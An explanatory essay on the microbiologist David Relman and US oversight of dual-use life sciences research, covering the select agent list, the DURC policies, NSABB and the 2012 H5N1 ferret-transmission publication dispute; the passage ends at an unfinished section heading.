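# David Relman on dual-use research of concern and the limits of oversight

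## Dual-use research, the American rules and David Relman's part in them

Dual-use research is research done for a beneficial purpose whose results someone could also use to cause harm. In biology, the main concern is research on microbes and toxins. A paper explaining how a virus makes people ill, for example, could help someone design a vaccine or spread the disease. David Relman, a microbiologist and infectious disease physician at Stanford University, has advised the US government on biological threats for about 25 years. For much of that time, he has also argued that its rules on dual-use research are too narrow. The rules rely heavily on lists, at first of dangerous microbes and later also of worrying kinds of experiment.

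A familiar case is the reconstruction of the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. *Science* published the work in October 2005. Having the virus lets a laboratory study why it was so deadly, but the published method could also, at least in principle, help others make it. Before the paper came out, the US health secretary asked a new panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), what to do. The board could only give advice. According to Shea's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (2007), a report for Congress, it agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse and asked for an accompanying editorial on the security questions. The board also suggested changes to the paper. *Science* ran the editorial but printed the paper without those changes (National Academies, *Dual Use Research of Concern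 in the Life Sciences*, 2017).

Almost any work in the life sciences could count as dual use. NSABB therefore defined a smaller category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). It covers research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel (supplies such as food, water and equipment). The word "directly" excludes work such as a study of how bacteria digest sugar, which might help a weapon-maker only after several further discoveries. When the government wrote the definition into policy in 2012, it added national security to the things at risk and required the threat to be "significant," with "broad potential consequences." Under that policy, researchers can carry out most DURC and usually publish it, with some extra care.

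Biosafety means preventing accidents, such as a researcher catching the virus under study or a pathogen escaping from the building. Biosecurity means preventing the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological materials and information. The decision to publish the research on the 1918 virus was therefore a biosecurity question, even though nothing physical left the laboratory. Surveys that the National Academies cite found 4,079 laboratory-acquired infections between 1930 and 1978, with 168 deaths, whereas the Academies count a single serious biosecurity incident in the United States, the anthrax letters of 2001. They warn that the data are incomplete because there is no uniform system for reporting such events.

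### The rules up to 2014

The select agent regulations came first, and they govern the microbes themselves. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 restricted who may work with certain highly dangerous agents. Two more laws in 2002 required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Agriculture to keep lists of agents that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, and to regulate anyone who holds them.

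An institution must register with the government before it may possess, use or transfer a listed agent. Each person with access must also register and undergo a federal background investigation. The institution has to write security, biosafety and incident response plans, all of which a federal agency reviews. Staff need training, and certain restricted experiments need federal review. Violations can bring civil fines. In 2022 the program had 8,516 registered people and 234 registered institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). The same report finds no other overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties. Almost all other American oversight consists of guidance or grant conditions.

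These duties attach mostly to the vial, the room and the people with keys. They have much less to do with what a laboratory learns and then tells the world. Elias Zerhouni, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), made the point when he opened NSABB's *Inaugural Meeting* (2005): the select agent laws could help with physical security, he told the members, "but this is not enough." (Relman's own complaint about the list, which he was soon to make in print, went further.)

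Worry about knowledge, as opposed to materials, had been growing since early 2001, when Australian researchers reported making a highly virulent strain of mousepox. The National Research Council, which then ran most of the National Academies' studies, set up a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in the fall of 2003, named seven classes of "experiments of concern" that might deserve extra discussion or review. This was a change of approach because it directed attention to what a scientist proposes to do with a microbe, as well as to which microbe the scientist has.

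The Fink committee wanted that review to start early. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, its authors have often presented the results at meetings and discussed them with colleagues, so an editor's objection comes rather late. The committee preferred to let scientists and journals govern publication themselves. It also endorsed a Reagan-era directive under which the government either classifies research or leaves it open.

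One of the Fink committee's seven recommendations led to the creation of NSABB. HHS chartered the board in March 2004, and HHS (2005) announced its 24 members on June 29, 2005, the day before they first met. They included virologists, physicians, at least one veterinarian, lawyers and a retired admiral who said he had spent his career in intelligence. The charter gave them twelve duties, including developing criteria for identifying dual-use research, proposing guidelines for overseeing it, helping to draft a code of conduct for scientists and advising on publication. They had no power to stop an experiment or hold back a paper. Between 2005 and 2012 the board reviewed six manuscripts. The National Academies observe that some people take that number to mean the problem is small, while others think it means nobody is finding the problematic work. The number alone can't settle the question,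 because journals don't pool figures on what they reject or alter for security reasons.

The definition of dual-use research of concern remained unsettled for years. Shea described several competing approaches in 2007. Some institutions defined it by pathogen, using the select agent list. Some experts asked whether a result had immediate uses in a weapon, whatever the organism. Others wanted to score research on common criteria, such as how easily a pathogen spreads and how sick it makes people. The Fink committee had offered its classes of experiment. Shea noted that a definition could also combine a list of pathogens with more general criteria.

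On March 29, 2012, after a public fight over two studies of H5N1 bird flu, the U.S. government issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012). It required federal agencies to review the research they fund or conduct for dual-use research of concern (DURC). Agencies had 60 days to count the projects within the policy's scope and 90 days to report how many were DURC. A companion policy, the *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), put similar duties on universities and other research institutions from September 2015.

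Both policies use the same two lists. One has 15 agents and toxins, all of them already select agents, including the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus, the smallpox viruses and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The other has seven categories of experiment, defined by their effects:

- making the agent more harmful
- defeating immunity or vaccination without a clinical or agricultural reason
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
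- making it hardier, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating a listed agent that has died out

The 2014 policy covers an American institution if it receives federal money for life sciences research and works with any of the 15 agents. The rules then apply to all its work with those agents, including projects without federal funding. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for the project at fault and for its other life sciences research.

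### One project through the tests

Suppose a team at a large state university wants to know why a respiratory virus spreads well in one animal species and badly in another. The team expects some of its experiments to produce a form of the virus that spreads more easily. The virus is on the list of 15, and the university has many federal grants.

The lead scientist must notify a review committee of at least five people at the university. The committee checks that the virus is on the list, then decides whether the work could produce any of the seven effects. Here it could, since greater transmissibility is one of them. The project counts as DURC only if the committee, after assessing the risks, also judges that someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat. Either way, the university has 30 days to tell the agency that funds the work.

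If the answer is yes, the committee weighs the expected benefits against the risks and, within 90 days, sends the agency a draft plan for reducing the risks. The agency should settle the plan within another 60 days, and the team should not do the work until the plan is final. A plan might change the design of the experiments, add safety or security measures, or set out how and when the team will publish. The committee reviews the plan at least once a year. If no plan seems adequate, the agency can classify the research, withdraw the money or ask the team to leave details out of its paper.

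Small changes to the project give quite different results.

| Change to the project | What the DURC policies require |
|---|---|
| A private foundation pays for it | The same review; the university notifies NIH, which refers the case to a suitable agency |
| The team only wants a better diagnostic test and expects none of the seven effects | The committee confirms this and stops; the lead scientist must keep watching for a change |
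| A company with no federal life sciences money does the work | Nothing, though the government encourages a voluntary review; the select agent regulations still apply |
| The virus is not one of the 15 | Nothing, whatever the experiment might produce; the university may choose to review it anyway |

If the virus is not on the list, the same team could plan the same experiment and expect the same result, and the new form of the virus might be just as dangerous. The project could fit the definition of DURC, which has no list in it, and still never come before the committee. In its 2014 policy, the U.S. Government cautioned institutions that research outside the policy's scope "may also constitute DURC" and left them free to review more. One defense of a short list is that it lets scientists quickly check whether the rules apply and keeps thousands of harmless projects out of committee review.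 The government also promised to study whether it should lengthen the lists. In May 2024 it published a broader policy meant to replace both earlier ones, and a year later an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace that one too, as the health department's preparedness office notes on its page *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*.

### Relman's career

Relman studied biology at MIT and medicine at Harvard, trained in infectious diseases at Massachusetts General Hospital, and joined the Stanford faculty in 1994. His early work was on finding unrecognized pathogens. He helped develop methods that identify a microbe from its genetic material, without growing it in a dish, and used them to find several, including the bacterium that causes Whipple's disease, a rare infection that mainly affects the gut. He then turned to the microbes that live in healthy people,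 now known as the human microbiome. A 2005 paper of his on the variety of bacteria in the gut has almost 11,000 citations, according to the University of Arizona's profile *David Relman, MD*. His work on uncataloged microbes may help explain why he distrusts a list of known ones as a guide to danger.

When NSABB first met, Relman was already chairing Stanford's biosafety panel and leading, with the virologist Stanley Lemon, a committee on how advances in biotechnology might change the threat from biological weapons. The National Academies published that committee's report, *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences*, in 2006. From 2007 to 2017 he chaired the Academies' Forum on Microbial Threats, and he was vice-chair of the committee that reviewed the science behind the FBI's investigation of the anthrax letters. He was president of the Infectious Diseases Society of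 America in 2012 and 2013. From 2013 to 2017 he was science co-director of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, where his colleagues included specialists in weapons and states. From May 2024 to January 2025 he was a senior advisor in the White House office for pandemic preparedness.

Relman's longest government role in this field was on NSABB, from 2005 to 2014. The board did not meet between November 2012 and October 2014, though in that time the government published both its draft policy for institutions (February 2013) and the final version (September 2014). In July 2014 NIH told the last 11 original members, including Relman, that it had found their replacements. NIH described this as routine rotation, and the members had served well past their original terms. Relman called the move "quite abrupt" in CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity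 board*. He said he was far more upset that the board had been "ignored and in essence, silenced" for two years while the science moved quickly. He had "some suspicion" that the changes reflected positions members had taken, but no objective evidence for it. Paul Keim, a former chair who was leaving at the same time, rejected the idea outright.

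## The case against pathogen lists, 2006 to 2010

The committee that Relman led with Stanley Lemon had to look five to ten years ahead. Its members knew that many readers would hope for a list of future threats, ideally with likely culprits and dates, but decided not to write one. In their 2006 National Academies report, they explained that the useful life of any such list "would likely be measured in months, not years."

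The members had seen RNA interference (a way of turning down particular genes), nanobiotechnology and synthetic biology all spread unexpectedly within a few years, and a list from just before then would probably have missed them. They concluded that no committee could formally assess the risks that far ahead. A forecast they quoted supports this conclusion. The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, thought a major terrorist attack with biological agents was likely by 2020, but none appears in the public record.

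In place of a list of microbes, the committee sorted technologies into four groups according to what they let people do:

- obtain new biological or molecular variety
- design a particular molecule or organism and then make it
- understand and manipulate whole biological systems
- produce, package and deliver biologically active material

An analyst can put a new technique into one of these groups as soon as it appears, then ask which other techniques it might combine with. The scheme is much less useful to an inspector or a prosecutor. The ordinary biotechnology industry uses techniques from all four groups, so a technique could not be outlawed just for belonging to one.

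The committee made five recommendations. It wanted scientific information to flow as freely as possible. It wanted officials to take a broader view of possible threats by considering the properties that make a pathogen or toxin dangerous and how technology might alter them. It asked for more scientific expertise inside the security agencies, including a new advisory group for the intelligence community, because NSABB's charter didn't cover forecasting such threats. It also called for a shared sense of responsibility among life scientists worldwide, and for stronger public health services, which would help in an attack or a natural outbreak.

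None of these measures would be enough alone. The National Academies committee compared them to fire prevention, where building codes, smoke detectors, sprinklers, hydrants and insurance together do more good than a fire truck on every block. It called this approach a "web of protection" but admitted that even the full combination could not guarantee safety. Some select agents might still be the most accessible option for an attacker without much technical skill, though the committee expected that to change as expertise spread.

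In 2006, this attack on a narrow list was closer to an argument against more regulation than a call for it. The committee thought that restrictions on information were unlikely to reduce misuse and would make it harder for society to defend itself. It also doubted that the laws behind the select agent rules would do much to keep listed agents away from terrorists.

Relman made a related case under his own name in a January 2006 essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Bioterrorism — Preparing to Fight the Next War* (2006). He wrote that biodefense needed "the optimal balance between fixed and flexible defenses." His example of a fixed defense was the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its border with Germany, which the German army largely went around in 1940. A vaccine stockpile against one listed microbe would be fixed in much the same way. Flexible defenses could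 help against whichever microbe appeared, and the Kurzweil Library's digest of the essay (2006) lists some: quick diagnostic tests on a chip, automated drug screening, and vaccine production that can expand fast.

### What a species name leaves out

Relman made the full argument in a February 2010 paper with Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York and another founding member of NSABB. The select agent list then had about 80 entries. Casadevall and Relman accepted that lists would remain, but they thought this one might be making the country more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics.

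Their first objection is biological. The list identifies microbes by species name, but microbiologists don't agree on what a bacterial species is. Standard laboratory tests sometimes fail to distinguish the anthrax bacterium from a close relative, and some strains of that relative cause an illness much like anthrax. The law has had the same problem with viruses. According to the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), Congress made it a crime to possess material sharing 85 percent or more of the smallpox virus's genome. It was unclear what "85 percent" meant, and on some readings the law would have covered the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. NSABB recommended repealing the law. In 2008 the Justice Department said that it applied only to viruses that cause smallpox, which left open how to tell that from a sequence.

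A species name also covers strains that differ greatly in how sick they make people. The government exempts some weakened strains, but scientists have to make the case for an exemption, which can require new experiments under the same rules they want to avoid. Casadevall and Relman pointed to the Pasteur strain, an old anthrax vaccine strain that remained regulated in 2010. It still has its own entry in the Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025).

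The threat from a microbe also depends on the host, because it causes disease only in someone susceptible to it. The smallpox virus would have been far less useful as a weapon when most people had immunity from vaccination than it is today. Countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone, and the same virus became one of the most feared agents on the list. Casadevall and Relman used similar reasoning to question the listing of the 1918 influenza virus. They noted that people have lived with related viruses for most of a century, and that doctors can now treat the bacterial pneumonia that killed many of the victims.

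This objection is biologically sound but a little unfair to the officials. The 2002 law requires them to consider vaccines, treatments and vulnerable groups when they decide what to list, so they do take the host into account. But the published list contains only names, which leave out the host and stay the same as a population's immunity rises or falls.

### The cost to research

Casadevall and Relman also argued that the list holds back the work that would make listed microbes less dangerous. Officials are more likely to list an agent that has no good vaccine or treatment. Listing then makes the research slower and more expensive, so the vaccine doesn't get developed and the agent stays on the list. The government had already conceded some of this when it removed a soybean disease from the list, partly because farming urgently needed research on how to control it.

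Casadevall and Relman searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found 1,049 papers on anthrax toxin and 171 on the anthrax capsule, the coat around the bacterium. Both matter in causing disease. But scientists could study the toxin with an exempt strain that has no capsule, while every strain with a capsule was on the list. Casadevall and Relman thought the regulations were the most likely explanation for what they called a 10-fold gap.

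The gap is about 6-fold (1,049 divided by 171 is 6.1), although the National Research Council quoted the 10-fold figure later that year without correcting it. Even a 6-fold gap is hard to interpret. The paper mentions that anthrax toxins have possible uses in treating disease, which would attract researchers with no interest in biodefense. It also doesn't split the counts by date. If toxin papers already outnumbered capsule papers six to one before the rules existed, the rules explain none of the difference. Comparing the ratio before and after 2002 would have been a much better test.

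Other researchers did make a before-and-after comparison, which Stephen Morse described in a review in *Pathogen Security* (2015). Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the select agent program. He was hardly neutral, having co-chaired the committee behind the original list, but he reported findings on both sides. According to Morse, a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. The figure fell from 17 to 3 for the anthrax bacterium, from 14 to 6 for Ebola virus, and from 26 to 17 for an unregulated bacterium.

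If the unregulated bacterium shows what would have happened without the rules, the extra cost per paper was roughly 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. That is a real sign of trouble, though the rules may not account for all of it. Morse notes that the study didn't allow for changes in the kind of research or in the price of laboratory animals and high-containment work. The total number of papers also rose, because so much new money arrived after 2001. The list clearly didn't stop research on these agents, but it may well have made each result more expensive.

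Scientists' views were also mixed. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20 percent of select agent researchers told Sandia National Laboratories that the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40 percent had spent research money on security upgrades. But in a later survey, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated.

The rules also raised concerns about sharing samples. An unregistered laboratory must destroy any listed microbe it finds or transfer it to a registered one. Casadevall and Relman had heard that many collections were lost when the rules took effect, which would hurt vaccine research and leave investigators with fewer samples to compare after an attack. They called this evidence anecdotal, and nobody seems to have counted the losses. Morse says the program worked hard to place unwanted collections elsewhere, and that some might have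 been lost anyway for lack of money.

Their other example was SARS. In 2003 laboratories in many countries exchanged samples quickly, identified the virus and helped to contain the outbreak within months. Casadevall and Relman doubted that this would have gone so well if the virus had been a select agent, with officials deciding whether to relax the rules and scientists worrying about prosecution. The National Research Council says the same concern was an early reason for leaving the SARS virus off the list in 2004, though officials added it in 2013.

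### Possession and complacency

The select agent rules punish unregistered possession regardless of intent, and for good reason. Under a 1989 law, prosecutors had to show that someone holding a dangerous microbe had no peaceful purpose, which is hard to prove. In 1995 police found three vials of plague bacteria in the car of an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group. No law prohibited having them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

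Casadevall and Relman understood why the law took this approach, but they objected that it places a heavy burden on people who mean no harm, while a determined attacker may find a way around it. They also feared that a published list might draw attention to the agents on it.

Their last objection is that if the government lists some microbes, people may come to assume that the others matter less, even though new diseases keep appearing. This is probably the hardest objection to test, because no one has measured how much attention unlisted microbes would have received without the list. Experience since then suggests that the concern was reasonable. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, mention Zika, which became a pandemic concern with almost no warning from experts. They extend the objection to the government's policy on dual-use research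 of concern, which has its own short list of agents, and compare the approach to "searching under the lamppost." The virus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic two years later was on no list because nobody had known it existed.

### What lists do well

Casadevall and Relman conceded a good deal to supporters of pathogen lists. A list gives the police and courts something definite to work with. It can also be a real barrier to obtaining microbes that are very hard to find in nature. The smallpox virus, which no longer circulates, is the clearest example, and they also included Ebola virus. They expected the benefit to be smaller for agents that occur in nature.

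The security record looks good. Morse reports that laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or releases between 2004 and 2010, and none of theft. Out of 3,412 transfers, investigators confirmed only one loss in shipment, and the FBI concluded that the sample had been destroyed at a shipping facility. Without a comparable count from before the rules, though, these figures can't show that the rules prevented any thefts. In *Trimming tiers*, Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025) point out that the government still has no way to measure how much the regulations reduce the risk.

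The strongest support for lists came from a National Research Council committee that studied an alternative. In 2006 NSABB had asked whether officials could regulate microbes by the properties encoded in their genes, such as the ability to cause disease, instead of by name. NIH passed the question to the council, whose committee concluded in 2010 that this wasn't possible and wouldn't be for the foreseeable future.

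The committee reasoned that it is hard to predict what a single protein does from its genetic sequence, harder to predict how several proteins act together, and harder still to predict what a whole organism does. The most difficult case is two organisms interacting in their natural surroundings, which is where infection and spread take place. A criminal law can't be based on guesses about all this. In its closing chapter, *Committee Findings and Conclusions*, the committee called a list of named agents "a reasonable model" for the regulations. It also observed that "select agent" is a policy label that depends partly on things like economic damage and public fear, which a gene sequence doesn't contain.

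The committee did see a more modest use for sequences. Officials could clearly define which sequences fall under each name already on the list, so that a company making DNA to order would know whether the law covered a given sequence. A database could also put a "yellow flag" on other worrying sequences, which would prompt questions without triggering any legal penalty. The committee offered both ideas for consideration but did not recommend them. It also considered an entirely new, designed pathogen implausible, a judgment that predates AI tools for designing biological sequences.

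### From about 80 agents to 63

Casadevall and Relman had ended their paper with four recommendations:

- cut the list to a handful of agents that almost everyone agrees are the worst, such as the smallpox virus
- exempt many more weakened strains, through a faster and more open appeals process
- publish the reasons for listing or leaving out each agent, using criteria that other scientists can check
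- develop new ways of ranking microbes that take account of both the microbe's genes and the host's defenses

According to the National Research Council's findings, the last of these was a long way off. The council largely supported the others. It wanted clear criteria and a ranking by risk, and it agreed with earlier advisers that a list of more than 80 agents spread attention too thinly.

In July 2010, as that committee was finishing its report, the White House issued an executive order directing the health and agriculture departments to rank the listed agents and consider removing some. The departments created a top group called Tier 1, which initially had 13 agents. They published the 20 criteria they had used, such as whether people or animals already have immunity. Laboratories working with Tier 1 agents must meet extra requirements, including stronger physical security and continuing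 checks on staff.

| Date | Entries on the list | Tier 1 entries |
|---|---|---|
| First list, 1996–97 | 42 (Morse) or 46 (Wells and colleagues) | – |
| 2008–2010 | 79 (Wells and colleagues) or 82 (National Research Council) | – |
| After the 2010 order | 65 (Morse) or 66 (Wells and colleagues) | 13 |
| January 2025 | 63 (Federal Select Agent Program) | 15 |

Counts for the same period differ slightly between sources.

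The latest cuts took effect on January 16, 2025. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), the departments removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people, along with a horse virus and a plant pathogen, and moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1. APHIS (2024), the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service, gave reasons much like those in the 2010 paper. It acknowledged that the regulations "limit the amount and types of research" on treatments and other countermeasures, and expected the removals to let more laboratories do such work safely.

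The list still has 63 entries, far more than a handful. It is about a quarter shorter than in 2010, and 44 of its entries concern human health, roughly as many as on the original list, which had no agents that affect only animals or plants. Tier 1 is closer to a handful, with 15 entries, including two forms of the smallpox virus and two livestock diseases. But Casadevall and Relman wanted a short list so that scientists could work more freely on everything else. Tier 1 mostly added requirements for the agents in it, and the other 48 are still under the select agent regulations.

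Agents also remain difficult to remove from the list. Wells and colleagues found no public procedure for removing an agent or moving it out of Tier 1, and called the system a "one-way street," though they welcomed the clearer criteria in the most recent review. Tier 1 has changed only twice, in 2017 and in the latest revision, and grew both times. The 2017 addition was a close relative of the anthrax bacterium that can cause a similar disease. Casadevall and Relman had written about this kind of borderline microbe seven years earlier.

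## Intent, capability and scientists' own norms, 2010 to 2017

A list of microbes leaves out the people who might misuse them. Relman considered those people in *The biological century*, a commentary published in *Nature Immunology* in April 2010, two months after his paper with Casadevall. Relman (2010) described the threat of misuse as depending on someone's intent to do harm and their capability to do it. In his account, risk depends on that threat, on how susceptible people, animals or plants are (vulnerability), and on how much damage would follow (consequence). The damage depends partly on diagnostic tests, treatments and public health services.

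A group that wants to spread a disease but has no trained biologist has intent but little capability, while most university laboratories have the reverse. If the public gets a good vaccine, the risk falls even though neither the group nor the laboratories have changed.

Other writers had tried to turn these relationships into equations, which Relman called "sometimes distracting and often misplaced." He thought it more useful to recognize that several factors create the risk and that each calls for different responses. The factors also affect one another, whereas multiplying separate estimates assumes that changing one leaves the others unchanged. Relman suggested that a technology for quickly making vaccines against almost any microbe might dissuade an attacker, reducing intent as well as vulnerability. An easy way to disrupt an important part of the immune system might encourage one.

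Relman argued that all the factors were growing, so the risk was too. This may well be right, but without numbers his scheme can't show how fast the risk is growing, or whether better vaccines might outweigh the spread of skills. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, had similar doubts about calculating risks and benefits. They thought nobody could assign the values with confidence, but that trying would at least make people discuss them.

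Relman worried about three groups of people. The first mean to do harm, and he cited documents from an al-Qaeda training camp in Afghanistan that showed an interest in biological weapons. The second, a larger group, have useful expertise and might be coerced or deceived into helping the first. The third are careless, such as a scientist who publishes a detailed way around an important medical countermeasure for no obvious beneficial purpose.

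Relman's definition of a threat doesn't fit careless scientists very well. A scientist with capability but no intent poses no threat under it, yet can still make an attack easier by adding to the capability of others. A background check might find a person with bad intentions but would probably pass a well-meaning scientist who publishes too much.

### A community of alert scientists

In 2010, Relman mainly proposed strengthening scientists' own norms. Biologists had no norm as well established as doctors' oath to keep their patients from harm. Their best precedent was the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where leading researchers proposed restraint in the new field of recombinant DNA, but many students had never heard of the conference.

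Relman wanted teachers to introduce the subject of misuse early and respected scientists to keep raising it throughout a career, through case studies and their own example. Because biologists work in different fields, they would need several kinds of role model. Laboratories could discuss misuse alongside fraud, plagiarism and the mistreatment of research subjects. He expected these norms to spread better in the local workplace, in the language scientists already use there, than through legal duties imposed from outside.

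He also expected the norms to help with detection, because a colleague in the same field and building is more likely than an inspector to notice that something is wrong. Relman called a community of alert scientists a "distributed, self-reinforcing, and adaptive protection system" and concluded that it was more effective than any law or regulation. He acknowledged that creative research often looks odd to other people, so scientists needed local networks of trusted colleagues who could judge how seriously to take a concern. They also needed working groups with national security officials, who understood threats better but knew less about biology.

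Relman gave no evidence that such a community works better than legislation. He warned the government against new checks on the reliability of laboratory staff partly because many of those checks were unproven, but the norms were unproven too. They seem most promising for scientists who are careless or might be deceived. A seminar won't dissuade a determined attacker, who may not even work near anyone who has attended one.

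### How much scientists knew

The best evidence on scientists' attitudes at the time came from the National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009), conducted with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The AAAS had almost 65,000 life scientists among its members and valid e-mail addresses for 24,194 of them. In 2007 it e-mailed a random sample of 10,000 from that group, and 1,570 finished the survey, a response rate of about 16 percent. The council warned against applying the results to American life scientists in general. People who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

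Of the 1,744 people who answered the relevant question, 260 (15 percent) said they had changed what they did because of dual-use concerns. Some had dropped projects, ended collaborations or kept results to themselves. This was more than some committee members had expected, and the government hadn't required any of it. But if none of the people in the sample who didn't answer had changed anything, the figure would be under 3 percent.

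| Measure | Respondents in favor |
|---|---|
| Lead scientists make the first assessment of their own work | 87% |
| Professional societies have codes of conduct | 82% |
| Students receive teaching on dual-use research | 68% |
| Institutions make training mandatory | 55% |
| Access to certain agents becomes more restricted | 47% |
| The federal government does more oversight | 26% |
| Publication of some findings is restricted | 21% |

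These answers suggest that scientists would accept Relman's approach more readily than regulation, but they don't show that it would work better. Two-thirds of respondents didn't know whether their professional societies had a code covering dual-use research.

The evidence the National Academies gathered for their 2017 report was no more encouraging. Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, told them that few faculty in his highly regarded department knew about NSABB's work, and that a scientist could have a very successful career with "essentially no engagement with this issue." That was one person's impression, and Stearns noted that there was little data. Journals weren't much better prepared. Only 7.7 percent of the 155 that replied to a 2011 survey had a written dual-use policy.

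Other critics thought that better awareness would not be enough. In *The dual use of research ethics committees*, Salloch (2018) examined a German proposal to have scientists' own ethics committees review this work. Salloch argued that professional ethics mainly governs members of a profession, whereas the people who misuse research may be outsiders. The committees also lack expertise in terrorism and may not have access to secret intelligence, and scientists have an interest in letting research go ahead because their careers depend on it. Salloch supported education and voluntary advice but wanted legal rules as well for high-risk work. Relman's working groups with security officials might have helped with the missing expertise, but not with the conflict of interest.

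### The H5N1 dispute

By January 2012 the H5N1 bird flu virus had caused 577 confirmed human infections, 340 of them fatal, according to *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012). It had never spread from person to person in a sustained way. Two NIH-funded teams, one under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other under Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, made forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers often use ferrets to study how flu might behave in people.

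Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a 2012 article reprinted from *Nature*, describes how the scientific community failed to discuss the risk of misuse before the bird flu work began. In 2006 NIH asked a panel of experts to set priorities for flu research, and the panel recommended studying how bird flu might come to spread between people. One of its members recalled that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface." In 2007 NSABB recommended that scientists watch for such risks in their own and their colleagues' projects, but few followed this advice. The concerns emerged only in September 2011, when Fouchier presented finished results at a conference.

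NSABB received the two manuscripts that October. On November 21, after more than 24 hours of conference calls, it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. Only approved scientists and health officials would see those details. The board had never asked for such a restriction before. Relman was one of the 22 members who signed its public explanation, *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (Berns, Casadevall and colleagues).

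*Science* and *Nature* agreed to withhold the details only if someone created a way to share them with people who needed them, and nobody did. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu researchers, recommended full publication. NIH then asked the board to reconsider. When the members met in March, NIH's director told them that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws would make it impossible to set up selective release quickly. They could therefore only recommend publishing each paper in full or not publishing it at all.

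The board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper, which described a less virulent hybrid virus. It supported publishing Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, subject to some scientific clarifications. Scientific American reports that Relman voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. He had seen "no data that convinced me that the virulence was any less" than in the original H5N1 strains, and he was still convinced by the evidence that the virus could spread between mammals.

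The main disagreement was over what the paper would allow someone to do. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority judged that the virus did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air, and that the data would not enable misuse in the near term. The minority thought the virus appeared to be both. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

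Fouchier argued that his critics had misunderstood the danger. According to Scientific American's *The Risks and Benefits of Mutant Flu Studies*, he said that his virus did not spread like pandemic flu and that ferrets infected through the air survived. The ferrets that died had the virus put directly into their airways. This was important evidence, but survival in ferrets couldn't show how people would fare, and even the members who voted to publish were uneasy about the uncertainty.

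The researchers also had a strong case for doing the work. Kawaoka pointed out that H5N1 was already circulating and constantly mutating, and might cause a pandemic naturally. Knowing which mutations mattered could help health officials watch for them. *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, a later defense, adds that only an experiment could show that this virus could spread between mammals before it did so in nature. That supports doing the experiment, but publishing every detail of the method needs a further argument.

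Part of the majority's argument was that countries where H5N1 was common might see redaction as the United States withholding useful health information from them, and might then share less themselves. The minority agreed that cooperation was essential, and both sides wanted a secure way to share sensitive results with people who needed them.

Relman also objected to how NIH had run the meeting, saying that it felt unbalanced and that he had too little time to assess new data that had not been peer reviewed. His colleague Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, complained in a letter that the presentations favored publication, but the NIH official in charge disputed this. Some observers questioned whether NIH, which had funded the research, should manage the board, since many members depended on its grants. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board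 who supported publishing both papers, admitted that the possibility of retaliation had crossed his mind, but said he voted according to his conscience. An NIH institute director called the idea of revenge "preposterous."

Two days before the March meeting, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* had published Osterholm and Relman's article *Creating a mammalian-transmissible A/H5N1 influenza virus* (2012) online. Its subtitle includes the terms "social contracts" and "prudence." Osterholm repeatedly said "You can't unring a bell" to explain why he favored caution over publication, though he supported the research.

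The idea of a social contract came up again at a workshop on H5N1. Relman co-chaired the committee behind the workshop and its report, the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Greg Kaebnick of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, told the workshop that science and society have no contract because scientists are part of society. Kaebnick worried that talk of a contract helps scientists claim self-governance as a privilege, and wanted committed non-scientists on the bodies that review research.

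Scientists did show some restraint of their own. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 others called for a 60-day pause in this kind of work, and researchers extended it until early 2013. But the two teams had already made the viruses and written the papers before the pause began.

### The toxin that seemed to have no antidote

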